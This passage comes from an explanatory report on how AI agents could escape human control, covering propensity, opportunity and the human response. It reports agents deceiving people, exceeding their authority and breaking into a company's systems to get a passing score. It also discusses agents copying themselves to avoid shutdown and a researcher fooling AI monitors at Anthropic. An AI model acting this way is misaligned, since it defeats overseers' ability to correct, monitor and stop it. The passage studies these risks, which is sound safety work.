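Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control also requires a harmful propensity and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to act on it. Even then, an attempt succeeds only if the human response fails.

#### Propensity

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July attack fits this pattern, since the agents broke into a company's systems mainly to get a passing score.

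An agent can start an escape without a lasting desire for freedom. It might copy itself elsewhere because it expects a shutdown to interrupt its task, or because a person has told it to. An escape that begins as a way of finishing one task might be easier to stop if the agent stops trying to escape once the task is done, but nobody has tested whether it would.

Companies run so many agents that even a rare tendency to attempt escape could matter. At a hypothetical rate of one attempt per 100,000 runs, a company that ran a million agents should expect about ten attempts. Tests with a few hundred runs would probably miss a rate that low.

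#### Opportunity

Opportunity depends on what an agent can access and what its operators allow it to do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that might use its access to cloud computing to create new computing resources or send model weights elsewhere. A customer service chatbot without that access doesn't have this opportunity, even if it runs on the same model.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause serious loss of control. People can create this state deliberately by giving a capable system more and more authority. The system can also contribute by exploiting weaknesses to expand its own access. The trigger could be an ordinary malfunction, so the system doesn't need to have a harmful aim.

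Stix and colleagues compare each later change in a system's abilities or permissions to another "roll of the dice". If each change had an independent 1% chance of triggering loss of control, the chance that at least one of 100 changes would trigger it would be 63%, the same as for the 100 escape attempts above. Years without an incident would therefore offer only limited reassurance if companies kept changing the systems and expanding their permissions.

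#### The human response

People could still stop an agent that had the ability, propensity and opportunity to escape. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate subcommittee that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use other AI systems to monitor the agents, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

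A METR researcher tested such monitoring by working inside Anthropic for several weeks while playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors were not reading the researcher's notes, and METR believes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been. A current model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that it would have great difficulty disabling or fooling the monitors.

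That protection may be weakening. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers had found reasoning the year before in an OpenAI model that people couldn't fully understand, Liu reports.

Detecting the agent helps only if someone can then stop it. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). The Hugging Face attack would probably meet this definition but not the Safety Report's, because OpenAI regained control by shutting down the models.

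The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models at short notice, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. This ability could have ended the July attack sooner if OpenAI had known its agents were responsible, but it would do much less against copies on hijacked devices.
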